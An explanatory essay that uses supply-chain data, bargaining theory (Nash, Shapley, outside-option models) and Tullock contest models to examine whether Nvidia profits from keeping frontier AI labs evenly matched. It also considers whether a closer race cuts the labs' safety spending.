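# How a dominant chip supplier's incentives affect the race between frontier AI labs

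## The chip market and the argument to be tested

Frontier labs are companies that develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The five with the most computing power are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each tries to build stronger models sooner than the others, which requires very large numbers of accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's accelerators. Buyers can replace its chips only partly, slowly or at high cost, which makes Nvidia a dominant supplier.

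A dominant chip supplier that sells to competing AI labs may earn more when several labs are closely matched than when one is far ahead. If so, it has a reason to help the weaker labs keep up, and a closer race may leave every lab with less time and money for safety. Whether this argument holds depends first on how the chips are made, who buys them and who ultimately uses them.

### From a design file to a lab

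Running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few calculations at a time, while an accelerator does thousands at once. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, a type of chip it first sold for video games. Labs use them for training, the long computation that produces a model, and for inference, running the finished model to answer users. A lab short of chips therefore has to choose between developing its next model and serving the customers of its current one.

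Nvidia does not manufacture its chips. In *Jensen Huang*, an interview with Nvidia's then chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the supply chain. Nvidia sends a file with the chip's layout to TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, a step called advanced packaging. Another Taiwanese firm assembles the packaged chips into racks, which go to data centres.

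Most of those data centres belong to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, the five biggest American hyperscalers held 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch's five also include Oracle and Meta, which keeps its chips for its own use. Newer and smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are called neoclouds.

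The labs come last in the chain, and several of them own few chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as renting almost all of their chips, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Epoch compares holdings by converting every chip into "H100-equivalents". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines a chip's H100-equivalent as its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. This reflects specified performance rather than performance in use, and most of the underlying chip counts could be off by about half in either direction.

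On that measure, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic at 1 million or more, and xAI at 600,000 to 700,000, most of them in its own data centres in Memphis. Google owned about 5 million and Meta 2.3 million, but both also use their chips for tasks such as ranking posts and advertisements, and Google rents many out. DeepMind and Meta's lab may each have had about half of their parent company's total. Together, the five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

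This complicates any argument about Nvidia and the labs in two ways. The first buyer of an Nvidia chip is usually a cloud company, which then decides who rents it. And much of the demand for accelerators comes from firms outside the frontier race, though their share may shrink over time. OpenAI, and probably Anthropic too, have been roughly quadrupling their computing power each year while the world's total triples. In Epoch AI's simple illustration, two labs that together start with 20% of the total and keep growing at that rate would have about 80% within five years.

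The labs also depend on Nvidia to very different degrees. Epoch models OpenAI's stock as entirely Nvidia chips. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips alongside two custom accelerators (chips that a large buyer designs or orders for itself), Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU. Google's own stock is mostly TPUs. Smaller developers could hardly avoid Nvidia in 2025. *The real winners of the AI Race*, a study of the 12 most valuable generative AI start-ups by the Dutch non-profit SOMO, found that 11 used Nvidia chips. Where start-ups also used other chips, these seemed to supplement Nvidia's rather than replace them.

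### Nvidia's position

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice the figure of a year earlier. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion of that. Nvidia reported revenue of $68.1 billion, $81.6 billion and $96.2 billion for the previous three quarters, bringing the total for the four quarters to about $362 billion.

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, was 74.8%, so about $75 of every $100 that a customer paid was available for research, overheads and profit. The margin stayed between 73.4% and 75.0% over five quarters. For the following quarter, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion and a margin of 71–72%, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing.

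The same filing splits data-centre revenue by type of customer. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion, and AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses for $47.5 billion. Revenue from the second group rose 195% in a year, which implies that hyperscaler revenue grew only about 70%. Nvidia was shipping its newest rack-sized system to hyperscalers including Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and to AI clouds including CoreWeave and Nebius. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), these were also the first results since the founder, Jensen Huang, stepped down as chief executive. The finance chief, Colette Kress, is running the company for now, so what Huang said about its strategy may not bind his successor.

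Estimates of Nvidia's dominance depend on what they count. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) cites industry estimates that put its share of high-end data-centre chips at around 80%. Epoch AI estimates that, as of January 2026, Nvidia accounted for a little over 60% of the total computing power of AI chips sold since 2022. That total includes the chips that Google and Amazon had made for themselves, many of which market-share estimates probably miss or undervalue. Epoch's figure is therefore a better measure of how much of the world's AI runs on Nvidia, but the 80% figure is more relevant to the choice facing a buyer that has no chip of its own.

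Software is one reason buyers stay with Nvidia. Nvidia's CUDA platform supplies ready-made code for its GPUs, and Koh explains that a firm that builds its products on CUDA ties its whole codebase to Nvidia, even when a rival's chip is cheaper or faster. But the largest buyers can afford to write their own software, and shipments of custom accelerators are growing quickly. The computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

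### How few sellers there are at each stage

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that make the other's AI work possible. Nvidia is upstream of cloud providers and labs, and TSMC and ASML are upstream of Nvidia. A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers that control over it gives control over the stages that follow.

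One way to look for chokepoints is to compare how concentrated the stages are. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, does this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. It squares each seller's market share, adds up the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

$$HHI = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 10,000 for a market with a single seller and 2,500 for a market with four equal sellers. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms. American authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

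Akimitsu estimates that one firm supplies about 86% of accelerators but gives no concentration index for them. The index is the sum of every seller's squared market share, so the square of that firm's share gives a minimum of about 7,400. Epoch's figure of 60% gives a minimum of 3,600.

| Stage | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |
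| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Accelerators, share in Akimitsu | 86% (one firm) | at least 7,400 | at most 1.4 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Accelerators, share in Epoch AI | over 60% (Nvidia) | at least 3,600 | at most 2.8 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

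The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a single service that routes requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models drew about two thirds of its traffic in July 2026, so the figure is weak evidence of how evenly matched the leading American labs are. The cloud figure covers all cloud services, not only those used for AI. As Akimitsu grants, citing earlier economists, a high index shows that a market has few sellers but does not by itself prove that they can dictate terms.

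Even so, lithography and packaging are more concentrated than chip design on either estimate of Nvidia's share, and memory is too on Epoch's. These stages may be the tighter chokepoints for another reason. A lab can avoid Nvidia by renting TPUs or Trainium chips, but the makers of rival accelerators still need advanced packaging and fast memory from the same few suppliers.

How long such shortages last is disputed. Huang told Patel that no bottleneck in the supply chain lasts more than two or three years, because manufacturers expand once they can see the demand. Patel replied that other guests had told him the exact opposite.

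Upstream supply bottlenecks can strengthen Nvidia, which orders scarce components years ahead. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer. A competitor with a good chip may find that the memory it needs has already been sold. The bottlenecks also keep Nvidia from quickly making more chips, so much of its influence on the race lies in deciding which customers get chips, how many and when.

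Nvidia can affect a lab through the prices it charges as well as through the chips it delivers. In Akimitsu's framework, when an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ%. Gallium, a metal that chips need in tiny amounts, could become much more expensive with little effect on the price of a chip. Accelerators, however, are a large part of a data centre's cost. If they made up half, a 10% increase in their price would make computing power about 5% more expensive.

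### The argument

The claim that Nvidia's interests make the AI race more dangerous rests on five premises:

1. The supplier earns more when its customers are evenly matched.
2. It has the means to help laggards, the labs that are behind but still competing.
3. It uses those means.
4. A closer race is more intense: labs spend more on getting ahead and develop more capable models faster.
5. A more intense race cuts safety spending, the money, compute and time that labs devote to making their models less likely to cause harm.

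The conclusion is that the supplier's interest works against a slower and safer race.

The premise about earnings would be false if a supplier did just as well with one strong customer. A lab far in the lead might earn enough to buy more chips than two struggling rivals combined. The balance between labs might also have no effect on Nvidia's prices, because in a shortage Nvidia sells every chip it can get made. If its gross margin stayed near 75% while one lab pulled far ahead, that would be weak evidence against the premise, since production costs and the mix of products also affect the margin. Whether the premise holds may also depend on which customers are meant. Nvidia could gain from having evenly matched cloud providers, which buy from it directly, and be indifferent to the balance between the labs that rent from them.

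Nvidia can give a laggard chips early, charge it less, or help it pay through loans, guarantees and investments. This help makes little difference if the laggard could have found the same computing power elsewhere, or if the help ends up with someone else, as it can when a laggard rents out its data centres. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 xAI, which had less than half of OpenAI's computing power, agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Early access to chips would also stop helping once anyone could buy as many as they liked.

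Any chip company would sell to weaker labs, so such sales alone do not show that Nvidia uses these means. The test is whether laggards get chips or terms that their order dates, order sizes and ability to pay do not explain. If they get no such advantage, or if the best terms go to the leader, the premise fails. Nvidia's intent matters less, because a policy of finding as many buyers as possible could keep laggards in the race just as well as a deliberate plan to even it out.

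The claim that closely matched labs race harder does not involve Nvidia. It would be wrong if evenly matched labs spent no more and moved no faster than labs with a clear leader among them. That could happen if the size of the prize or customer demand drives the labs, rather than the rival a few months behind. The claim would also be wrong if closely matched labs found it easier to agree on a slower pace.

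Safety spending can be measured as an amount or as a share of a lab's total budget. A lab that doubles its total budget and raises its safety budget by half increases the amount but reduces the share. The premise is clearly wrong if labs under greater pressure spend at least as much by both measures, for instance because a harmful failure would drive customers away. If only the share falls, whether the premise holds depends on how much more safety work a stronger model needs.

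All five premises have to hold for the whole conclusion to follow. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three. But part of the argument can still hold if some premises fail. If a closer race is more intense but doesn't reduce safety spending, Nvidia's interest would still work against a slower race, but it wouldn't make each lab less careful. If Nvidia gains from a close race but does nothing to bring one about, its interest is real but has so far had no effect on the labs.

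## Why a supplier bargains better when its customers are evenly matched

A supplier has a strong bargaining position with its largest customer if it could sell the same chips to someone else for nearly as much. This is the main reason for the first premise, that the supplier earns more when its customers are evenly matched. How much more it earns depends on the rules of the bargaining, and under some rules it earns nothing extra.

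### Bargaining with a single lab

Suppose a lab using Nvidia's chips can earn $100 more than the combined cost of making the chips and running the lab. That $100 is the surplus from the deal, and the price of the chips determines how Nvidia and the lab divide it. Neither will accept less than its outside option, which is what it would get if the deal failed.

Economists usually predict the division with the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. As Schmal (2023), in *Downstream Profit Effects of Horizontal Mergers*, sets it out, the supplier and the buyer settle on the division that maximises

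$$(\pi_S - d_S)^{\lambda} \times (\pi_L - d_L)^{1-\lambda}$$

Here $\pi_S$ and $\pi_L$ are what the supplier and the lab receive, $d_S$ and $d_L$ are their outside options, and λ is the supplier's bargaining weight, between 0 and 1. With equal weights, each side gets its outside option plus half of whatever is left. If $T$ is the total surplus, the supplier gets

$$\pi_S = d_S + \tfrac{1}{2}(T - d_S - d_L)$$

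With a surplus of 100 and no alternatives on either side, the supplier and the customer each get 50. If the supplier could earn 40 elsewhere, only 60 is left to divide, and the supplier gets 40 + 30 = 70. So each extra dollar the supplier could earn elsewhere adds 50 cents to its share, even if it never takes up the alternative. *The Economics of Buyer Power*, a speech by Inderst on retail supply, gives an example close to the chip market: a supplier with fixed capacity can sell more to its other buyers if talks with one of them fail.

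The complication is that those other buyers bargain too. What the supplier could earn elsewhere depends on how well it would do against them.

### A leader, a laggard and one supplier

In a simple model, a supplier S can sell chips to a leading lab A and a laggard B. The joint surplus is 100 if S supplies A, whether or not it also supplies B, and v if it supplies only B. Without S there is no surplus. B therefore adds no surplus when A has chips. This would be the case if the two labs want the same customers, or if S has only enough chips for one of them. v measures how good a replacement B would be for A.

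The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a surplus among three or more parties. Montez, in *One-to-many bargaining with indissoluble agreements*, describes it as follows. The parties arrive in a random order, and each receives whatever its arrival adds to the surplus of those already present. A party's Shapley value is its average payment over all possible orders. Three parties can arrive in six orders:

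| Order of arrival | S receives | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| S, B, A | 0 | 100 − v | v |
| A, S, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, S | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, S, A | v | 100 − v | 0 |
| B, A, S | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | 50 + v/6 | 50 − v/3 | v/6 |

The supplier's average can also be written as

$$\frac{100}{3} + \frac{100 + v}{6}$$

because S arrives last in a third of the orders, just after A alone in a sixth, and just after B alone in another sixth.

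The rule is worth using, even though labs don't arrive in random order, because it matches a kind of bargaining in which S and each lab gain equally from dealing with each other. Suppose v is 20. If talks with A broke down, S would split 20 with B and get 10. If talks with B broke down, S would split 100 with A and get 50. The Shapley value gives S 53.3, which is 43.3 more than it would get without A and 3.3 more than it would get without B. A's share is also 43.3 and B's is also 3.3, so S and each lab gain equally from their deal.

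If B catches up, v rises to 90. S can then get 45 from B, instead of 10, if talks with A fail.

| | Weak laggard (v = 20) | Strong laggard (v = 90) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier S | 53.3 | 65.0 | +11.7 |
| Leader A | 43.3 | 20.0 | −23.3 |
| Laggard B | 3.3 | 15.0 | +11.7 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 0 |

S would pay up to 11.7 to strengthen B, even though doing so leaves the total at 100. Everything S and B gain comes out of A's share.

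This also means A has more at stake than S does. A could pay S 15 to leave B weak, and both would be better off than with a strong B. S would have 68.3 instead of 65, and A would have 28.3 instead of 20. So S still has a reason to strengthen B only if A can't buy such a promise, perhaps because A couldn't check that S was keeping it, or if B can find the money to outbid A.

"Evenly matched" is also a slightly misleading description of what S wants. If A got worse until both labs were worth 90, the race would be even, but S would get only 60, less than it gets with A at 100 and B at 90. In this example, S gains when the laggard speeds up and loses when the leader slows down, which matters for anyone hoping that the labs will converge on a slower pace.

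### How much depends on the rules of bargaining

The gain of 11.7 comes from one set of rules. The same two labs give very different results under others:

| Situation | S gets with v = 20 | S gets with v = 90 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| If one deal fails, the others reopen (Shapley value) | 53.3 | 65.0 | 11.7 |
| Signed deals stay binding | 60.0 | 95.0 | 35.0 |
| B is only a fallback, and fallbacks count only if they beat the deal | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
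| Same rule, but B bids against A | 50.0 | 90.0 | 40.0 |
| S can name its price | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| Deals reopen, but outsiders would pay 80 for the chips | 90.0 | 91.7 | 1.7 |

The rule that gives the Shapley value comes from work on wages. *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1996) studies a firm whose contracts can't commit either the firm or its employees to a wage or a job. It shows that in outcomes no party would want to renegotiate, the firm's profit is a generalised form of the Shapley value. The two-lab example is the same model, with S as the firm and the labs as the workers. The key assumption is that if talks with one lab fail, S has to negotiate afresh with the other, which knows that S now has no other lab to sell to.

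Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2015) proved in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values* that the step-by-step game Stole and Zwiebel meant to produce this result doesn't do so. In that game, the firm negotiates with identical workers one at a time in a fixed order. If talks with one worker break down, that worker leaves and the negotiations start again with those who remain. An extra dollar for an early worker leaves less to divide with the last one, whose wage falls by 50 cents, so the firm resists the early worker's demand less than it otherwise would. With two workers, the firm gets a quarter of the gains from trade instead of a third. Brügemann and colleagues restore the Shapley value with a different game, in which a worker who turns down the firm's counteroffer goes to the back of the queue.

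A model by de Fontenay and Gans suits dealings between companies better. In it, each company sends a separate negotiator to each set of talks, and under certain assumptions the result is again related to the Shapley value. The model's weakness is that it assumes a company's negotiators can't talk to each other. The order of talks matters for a chip supplier, which may keep less than the example suggests if it has to settle with its customers one by one.

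Binding contracts have a larger effect. Montez considers a supplier that must honour the deals it has already signed when talks with another customer fail. Each customer then gets half of what it adds to the total, or as much as the supplier gets if that is less. A adds 100 − v and gets half of that, while B adds nothing and gets nothing. That leaves S with 50 + v/2, so B's catching up is worth 35 to S, three times as much as before. This is because B can't ask for better terms if talks with A break down, so S would keep all of any extra surplus that B creates.

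So if labs sign chip orders that bind both sides for years, the supplier has a stronger reason to keep a second lab competitive. But the lagging lab gains nothing from its own improvement in this version of the example, and the supplier might have to pay for all of it.

#### When a fallback is too weak to matter

Some economists hold that an alternative improves a party's terms only if it is worth more than the party would get from the deal anyway. This is the "outside option principle". Inderst and Wey (2010), in *Countervailing Power and Dynamic Efficiency*, apply it to buyers who might leave a supplier, and the same logic applies to a supplier who might leave a buyer. S and A would split 100 equally, so S would get 50. If S dealt with B instead and split v with it, S would get at most 45, even if B were the strong laggard. S's threat to switch would therefore not be credible, and strengthening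 B would not improve S's terms with A.

If S can get the two labs to bid against each other for the same chips, however, B would pay up to 90, and A would have to match it. Under the principle, the supplier's gain is therefore either zero or very large, depending on whether the laggard is also bidding while the leader negotiates.

#### Named prices and sold-out chips

If S can set a take-it-or-leave-it price, it charges A the full 100 and doesn't need B. The bargaining case for premise 1 therefore works only if the leader has some bargaining power of its own. We can't tell from Nvidia's high gross margin how much power its customers have, because the margin doesn't show what a chip is worth to the buyer.

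A supplier that announces the same terms to everyone may still gain from having several rival customers. *On the profitability and welfare effects of downstream mergers* (2011) models a supplier that publicly offers all buyers one tariff, with a fixed fee and a price per unit. The buyers compete, and they could also get the input from a less efficient source. When buyers merge, the supplier's best wholesale price falls. The fewer rivals a buyer has, the more it would earn using that source, so the supplier has to offer it a better deal to keep it.

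Shortages weaken the case for premise 1, because chips that A doesn't take can go to anyone else in the queue, not just to B. Suppose buyers outside the frontier race would pay 80 for the chips that A wants. S can then count on 80 whatever happens with the labs. It gets 90 even when B is weak, and strengthening B adds only 1.7.

The most serious difficulty in applying this argument to Nvidia today is probably that so much demand comes from outside the frontier labs. Other buyers could take many of the chips that one lab didn't buy, though they may not be able to absorb a very large order at the same price. If a few labs came to account for most of the demand, Nvidia would find it much harder to replace a strong second lab with outside buyers.

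If chips were plentiful and the labs served separate markets, the bargaining effect would disappear. The total would be 100 + v, and S would get half of what each lab brings. A would keep 50 however strong B became. S would still want B to grow, but only because B would be a bigger customer.

The supplier also decides how many chips to order from its manufacturers, so a shortage is partly its own choice. In *Downstream mergers and producer's capacity choice*, Montez found that mergers among buyers lead a producer to build more capacity if capacity is cheap and less if it is expensive. He attributes this to two opposing effects. Mergers change hold-up, the risk that buyers take part of the return on an investment once the producer has made it, and they change how far bargaining erodes the producer's returns on extra capacity. A supplier facing one dominant lab therefore might not produce the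 same number of chips as one facing two equal labs, although the two-lab example holds that number fixed.

### When extra chips cost more to make

The link between bargaining and customers of equal size is clearest when the supplier's unit costs rise with output. Inderst and Wey (2003), in *Bargaining, Mergers, and Technology Choice in Bilaterally Oligopolistic Industries*, extended the analysis to markets with a few suppliers and a few buyers, and showed that negotiations between pairs of firms again produce the Shapley value. Whether buyers gain by merging depends on the supplier's unit costs. An earlier working paper, *Bargaining, mergers, and technology*, finds that buyers are more likely to merge if those costs rise with output, and less likely if they fall.

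*Buyer Power*, a set of lecture slides by Inderst (2008), explains why a supplier bargains better when its customers are evenly matched. Each buyer negotiates over the extra cost of serving it when the supplier is already serving everyone else. A small buyer therefore negotiates over the last units, which cost the most to produce. A buyer that takes the whole output negotiates over all the units, including the cheaper early ones.

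A simple cost function shows the size of the effect. Suppose producing $x$ units costs $x^2$, and the supplier sells ten units in all, for a total cost of 100. A single buyer negotiates over the full cost of 100. If two buyers take five each, the supplier saves 100 − 25 = 75 by not serving one of them, so each negotiates over 75, and the two amounts add up to 150. If one buyer takes nine units and the other takes one, the amounts are 99 and 19, or 118 together. With $X$ units in total and $s_i$ for each buyer's share, the general formula for this cost function is

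$$\text{costs on the table} = X^2 \left(2 - \sum_i s_i^2\right)$$

The sum of squared shares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, applied to customers instead of sellers. The less concentrated the customers are, the more of its cost the supplier can bring into the negotiations. If each buyer covers half the cost brought into its negotiation, moving from a nine-to-one split to an equal split adds 16 to the supplier's profit, provided that the buyers' total revenue stays the same.

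*Buyer Power and Supplier Incentives* (Inderst and Wey, 2007) shows that large buyers can get better terms when a supplier has rising marginal costs or limited capacity, partly because they can erode the supplier's outside option. If a customer that takes nine tenths of the output stops buying, the remaining customers can't easily use what it leaves behind.

This fits Nvidia in the short run, since bottlenecks in packaging and memory probably make each extra batch of chips cost more than the last. Over a longer period, the relationship could weaken or even reverse if larger volumes bring costs down. Small orders would then cost less per chip to add than large ones, and a large customer would lose its advantage.

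The formula applies only to direct buyers, which for Nvidia are mostly cloud companies. A neocloud that grew by taking business from Microsoft would improve Nvidia's bargaining position even if both rented all their chips to the same lab.

The second is that the 2003 and 2007 models leave out rivalry between buyers, as Inderst and Wey point out in their 2010 paper. Frontier labs care very much what other labs pay, unlike the buyers in those models.

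### When the customers are rivals

Once buyers compete with each other, it is no longer obvious that a supplier gets a better price from two of them than from one. In *Bilateral Monopolies and Incentives for Merger*, Horn and Wolinsky (1988) combined a model of bargaining over inputs with a model of two competing firms, and found that incentives to merge are quite different when firms bargain for their inputs. Schmal analyzes the case with one supplier and two buyers, and contrasts it with a 1996 model by von Ungern-Sternberg that leads to the opposite conclusion.

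In Schmal's numerical version, the buyers sell identical products to consumers, and the final price is 1 minus the total quantity sold. The buyers' only cost is the input, which they pay for by the unit, and the supplier has no costs. The supplier's income below is the input price times the quantity in Schmal's results.

| Model | Input price, two rivals | Input price, one merged buyer | Supplier's income, two rivals | Supplier's income, one merged buyer |
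|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horn and Wolinsky | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.093 | 0.094 |
| Von Ungern-Sternberg | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.160 | 0.111 |

In Horn and Wolinsky's model, the merged buyer pays 50% more per unit than the two rivals do. A rival that gets a lower input price takes sales from its competitor, so it buys a lot more. A merged buyer has no competitor to take sales from, so its orders rise less when the price falls. That difference leads the supplier to accept a lower price from each rival. This is only weak evidence against premise 1, because the merged buyer also buys fewer units, and the supplier's income is only about 1% higher than with two rivals.

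Von Ungern-Sternberg's supplier earns 44% more with two rivals. Two assumptions explain why his result differs from Horn and Wolinsky's. First, when talks with one buyer fail, Horn and Wolinsky assume the other buyer carries on as if they had succeeded, while von Ungern-Sternberg assumes it expands to fill the gap, which gives the supplier a much better fallback. Horn and Wolinsky thought that letting the remaining buyer expand wouldn't change the direction of their result. Second, von Ungern-Sternberg assumes that buyers don't use a lower price to take business from each other. He argues that because the supplier deals with its buyers repeatedly, letting one grow because of a special discount would lead all the others to make tougher demands next time.

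Neither model fits the AI race on both points. A lab would surely take chips that its rival had given up, at least while chips are scarce, as in von Ungern-Sternberg's model. But it would also use cheaper chips to get ahead, as in Horn and Wolinsky's. Both models also assume a fixed price per unit, whereas a large customer might negotiate prices, quantities and financing together. And both compare having two buyers with having one, which is a bigger difference than the one at issue here, the second lab being weaker or stronger.

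These results make premise 1 plausible but far from guaranteed. The supplier's advantage is largest when the second lab could take over much of the leader's order but few outsiders could. It can shrink if intense competition between the labs lowers the total profit to be shared.

### When the laggard might take the lead

Support for a lagging lab takes time to work, and S can't be sure that B will stop at 90. Suppose it costs S 20 to lift B from 20 to 90. If the labs then stay close, S gains 11.7 in every round of deals and recovers the 20 within two rounds. But if B overtakes A after the first round, so that B alone is worth 100 and A alone only 20, S goes back to getting 53.3 a round. It has then spent 20 to gain 11.7, and it now has a reason to help A.

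A supplier with this motive has no lasting loyalty to any lab. It would support whichever lab is behind and stop once the gap had closed. Judging when to stop seems hard, though, because one good model can change the ranking.

Overtaking does less harm to S if the new leader is better than the old one, and a large enough increase in the total outweighs S's loss of bargaining power. If B alone were worth 150 and the total also rose to 150, S would get 78.3 even if A's value fell to 20. S gets only 65 from two closely matched labs sharing a total of 100.

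### More customers, more equal customers and dependent customers

A supplier that invests in a weaker lab may want any of three things, and they don't always point to the same lab. Starting from the case with a weak laggard, where S gets 53.3, the effects are:

| Change | S gets | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A third lab enters, as weak as B | 55.0 | +1.7 |
| B catches up from 20 to 90 | 65.0 | +11.7 |
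| A gets chips of its own that would earn it 40 without S | 33.3 | −20.0 |

Each additional customer improves the supplier's bargaining position by less than the one before. If any lab could fully replace any other, S would get 50 with one lab, 66.7 with two and 75 with three. The second lab adds 16.7, but a sixth would add only 2.4. A supplier that can sell to five frontier labs already has most of this benefit, unless four of them are too weak to be good alternatives. New customers may also increase total sales, which is a separate reason to want them.

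The largest number in the table is for the leader's own chips. Even if A keeps buying from S and never runs a model on its custom accelerators, having them reduces S's payoff by 20 because A needs a deal less. Under the outside option principle, however, a fallback worth 40 wouldn't affect a negotiation in which A already expects 50.

In Inderst and Wey's 2010 model, which includes competing buyers, a buyer must pay a fixed cost to leave the supplier, such as the cost of developing a replacement. Only a large buyer can spread this cost over enough units to make a threat to leave credible. When the same number of outlets belongs to fewer, larger buyers, the supplier's total profit falls. Each buyer's outlets are in separate markets, so profit falls because the buyers are larger, not because any market has lost a competitor.

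In their model, strong rivals could help a supplier in a second way. A buyer that leaves must compete with others that still use the supplier's product, and the better the terms those others get, the less the buyer would earn on its own. A lab that gave up Nvidia's chips for a less developed alternative could get through a few bad months if its nearest rival were two years behind, but might lose its lead if the rival were close. Strengthening B would then weaken A's threat to switch to its own chips. But strengthening B could also backfire, since a lab whose share of the surplus has dropped from 43.3 to 20 has less to lose by leaving.

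A supplier worried mainly about custom accelerators would help the labs that depend on it most, rather than the labs that are furthest behind. Nvidia would therefore favour OpenAI over Google DeepMind, which has its own TPUs. This would narrow the gap between the two labs when OpenAI is behind and widen it when OpenAI is ahead.

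## How an even race raises spending on chips

In the bargaining examples, a closer race gives the supplier a larger share of the same surplus. A closer race could also help the supplier by making the labs buy more chips. This second reason for premise 1 depends on premise 4, which claims that closely matched labs race harder. Economists study that claim with models of contests, in which every competitor expends effort but only one wins the prize.

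### A contest between two labs

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth $V$, such as the profit from having the best model. They put in efforts $x_1$ and $x_2$, where effort means progress towards a better model, not money. In a Tullock contest, each lab's chance of winning is its share of total effort.

A unit of effort costs the labs $c_1$ and $c_2$. A lab whose engineers get more out of each chip has a lower unit cost. If all the money goes on chips, the first lab's expected profit is

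$$\frac{x_1}{x_1+x_2}V - c_1x_1$$

Each lab adds effort until one more unit would raise its expected winnings by exactly what that unit costs. For the two labs, this means

$$\frac{x_2}{(x_1+x_2)^2}V = c_1 \qquad \frac{x_1}{(x_1+x_2)^2}V = c_2$$

Adding the two conditions gives total effort:

$$x_1+x_2 = \frac{V}{c_1+c_2}$$

Putting this back into the conditions gives each lab's own effort, $x_1 = Vc_2/(c_1+c_2)^2$ and $x_2 = Vc_1/(c_1+c_2)^2$. Multiplying each by its unit cost shows that the two labs spend the same amount, and that together they spend

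$$\frac{2Vc_1c_2}{(c_1+c_2)^2}$$

With a prize of 100, the results are:

| Situation | Unit costs | Spending on chips | Total effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader well ahead | 1 and 3 | 37.5 | 25 | 75% |
| Laggard catches up | 1 and 1 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Both end up in the middle | 2 and 2 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Leader falls back | 3 and 3 | 50 | 16.7 | 50% |

When the laggard catches up, the labs' spending on chips rises by a third and the effort in the race doubles. The leader's expected profit drops from 56.25 to 25, while the laggard's rises from 6.25 to 25. Their combined expected profit falls by 12.5, which equals the increase in their spending on chips.

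The last two rows matter for the wider argument because total spending depends only on the ratio between the two costs, while total effort depends only on their sum. A supplier therefore earns the same revenue whether the labs become even because the leader's costs rise or because the laggard's costs fall, although the race slows down in the first case and speeds up in the second. An even race guarantees the extra spending that premise 4 predicts, but not faster development.

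The gain from evening out the race also depends on how wide the gap was. The labs spend 16.5 if the laggard's costs are ten times the leader's, 44.4 if they are double, and 48 if they are 50% higher. Eliminating that last 50% gap adds only about 4% to spending. A supplier would therefore gain much more by helping a lab that is falling out of the race than by closing a small gap between leading labs.

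All this assumes the prize stays at 100. Two equally good labs may get into a price war, which would make winning worth less. If the prize fell below 75, the two equal labs would spend less than the unequal ones did, and the supplier would be worse off.

### Whether laggards lose heart

Unequal labs spend less in this model because the laggard is discouraged. The more effort the leader makes, the less worthwhile the laggard's effort becomes, so the laggard cuts back. The leader then faces less competition and can cut back too.

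Tullock's model has only one round. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, modelled a race over time in which nobody knows how quickly research will produce results and each side responds to the other's position. In their main model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows.

Discouragement is partly an assumption of the model, though. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) points out that under the Tullock formula, whenever the players are unequal, more effort by the leader lowers the trailing player's return. The paper calls this suppression and argues that contest theory has neglected the opposite effect, empowerment. Both could well occur among AI labs. For example, if a trailing lab can copy a leader's published methods, the leader's progress may make the trailing lab's next chip more useful.

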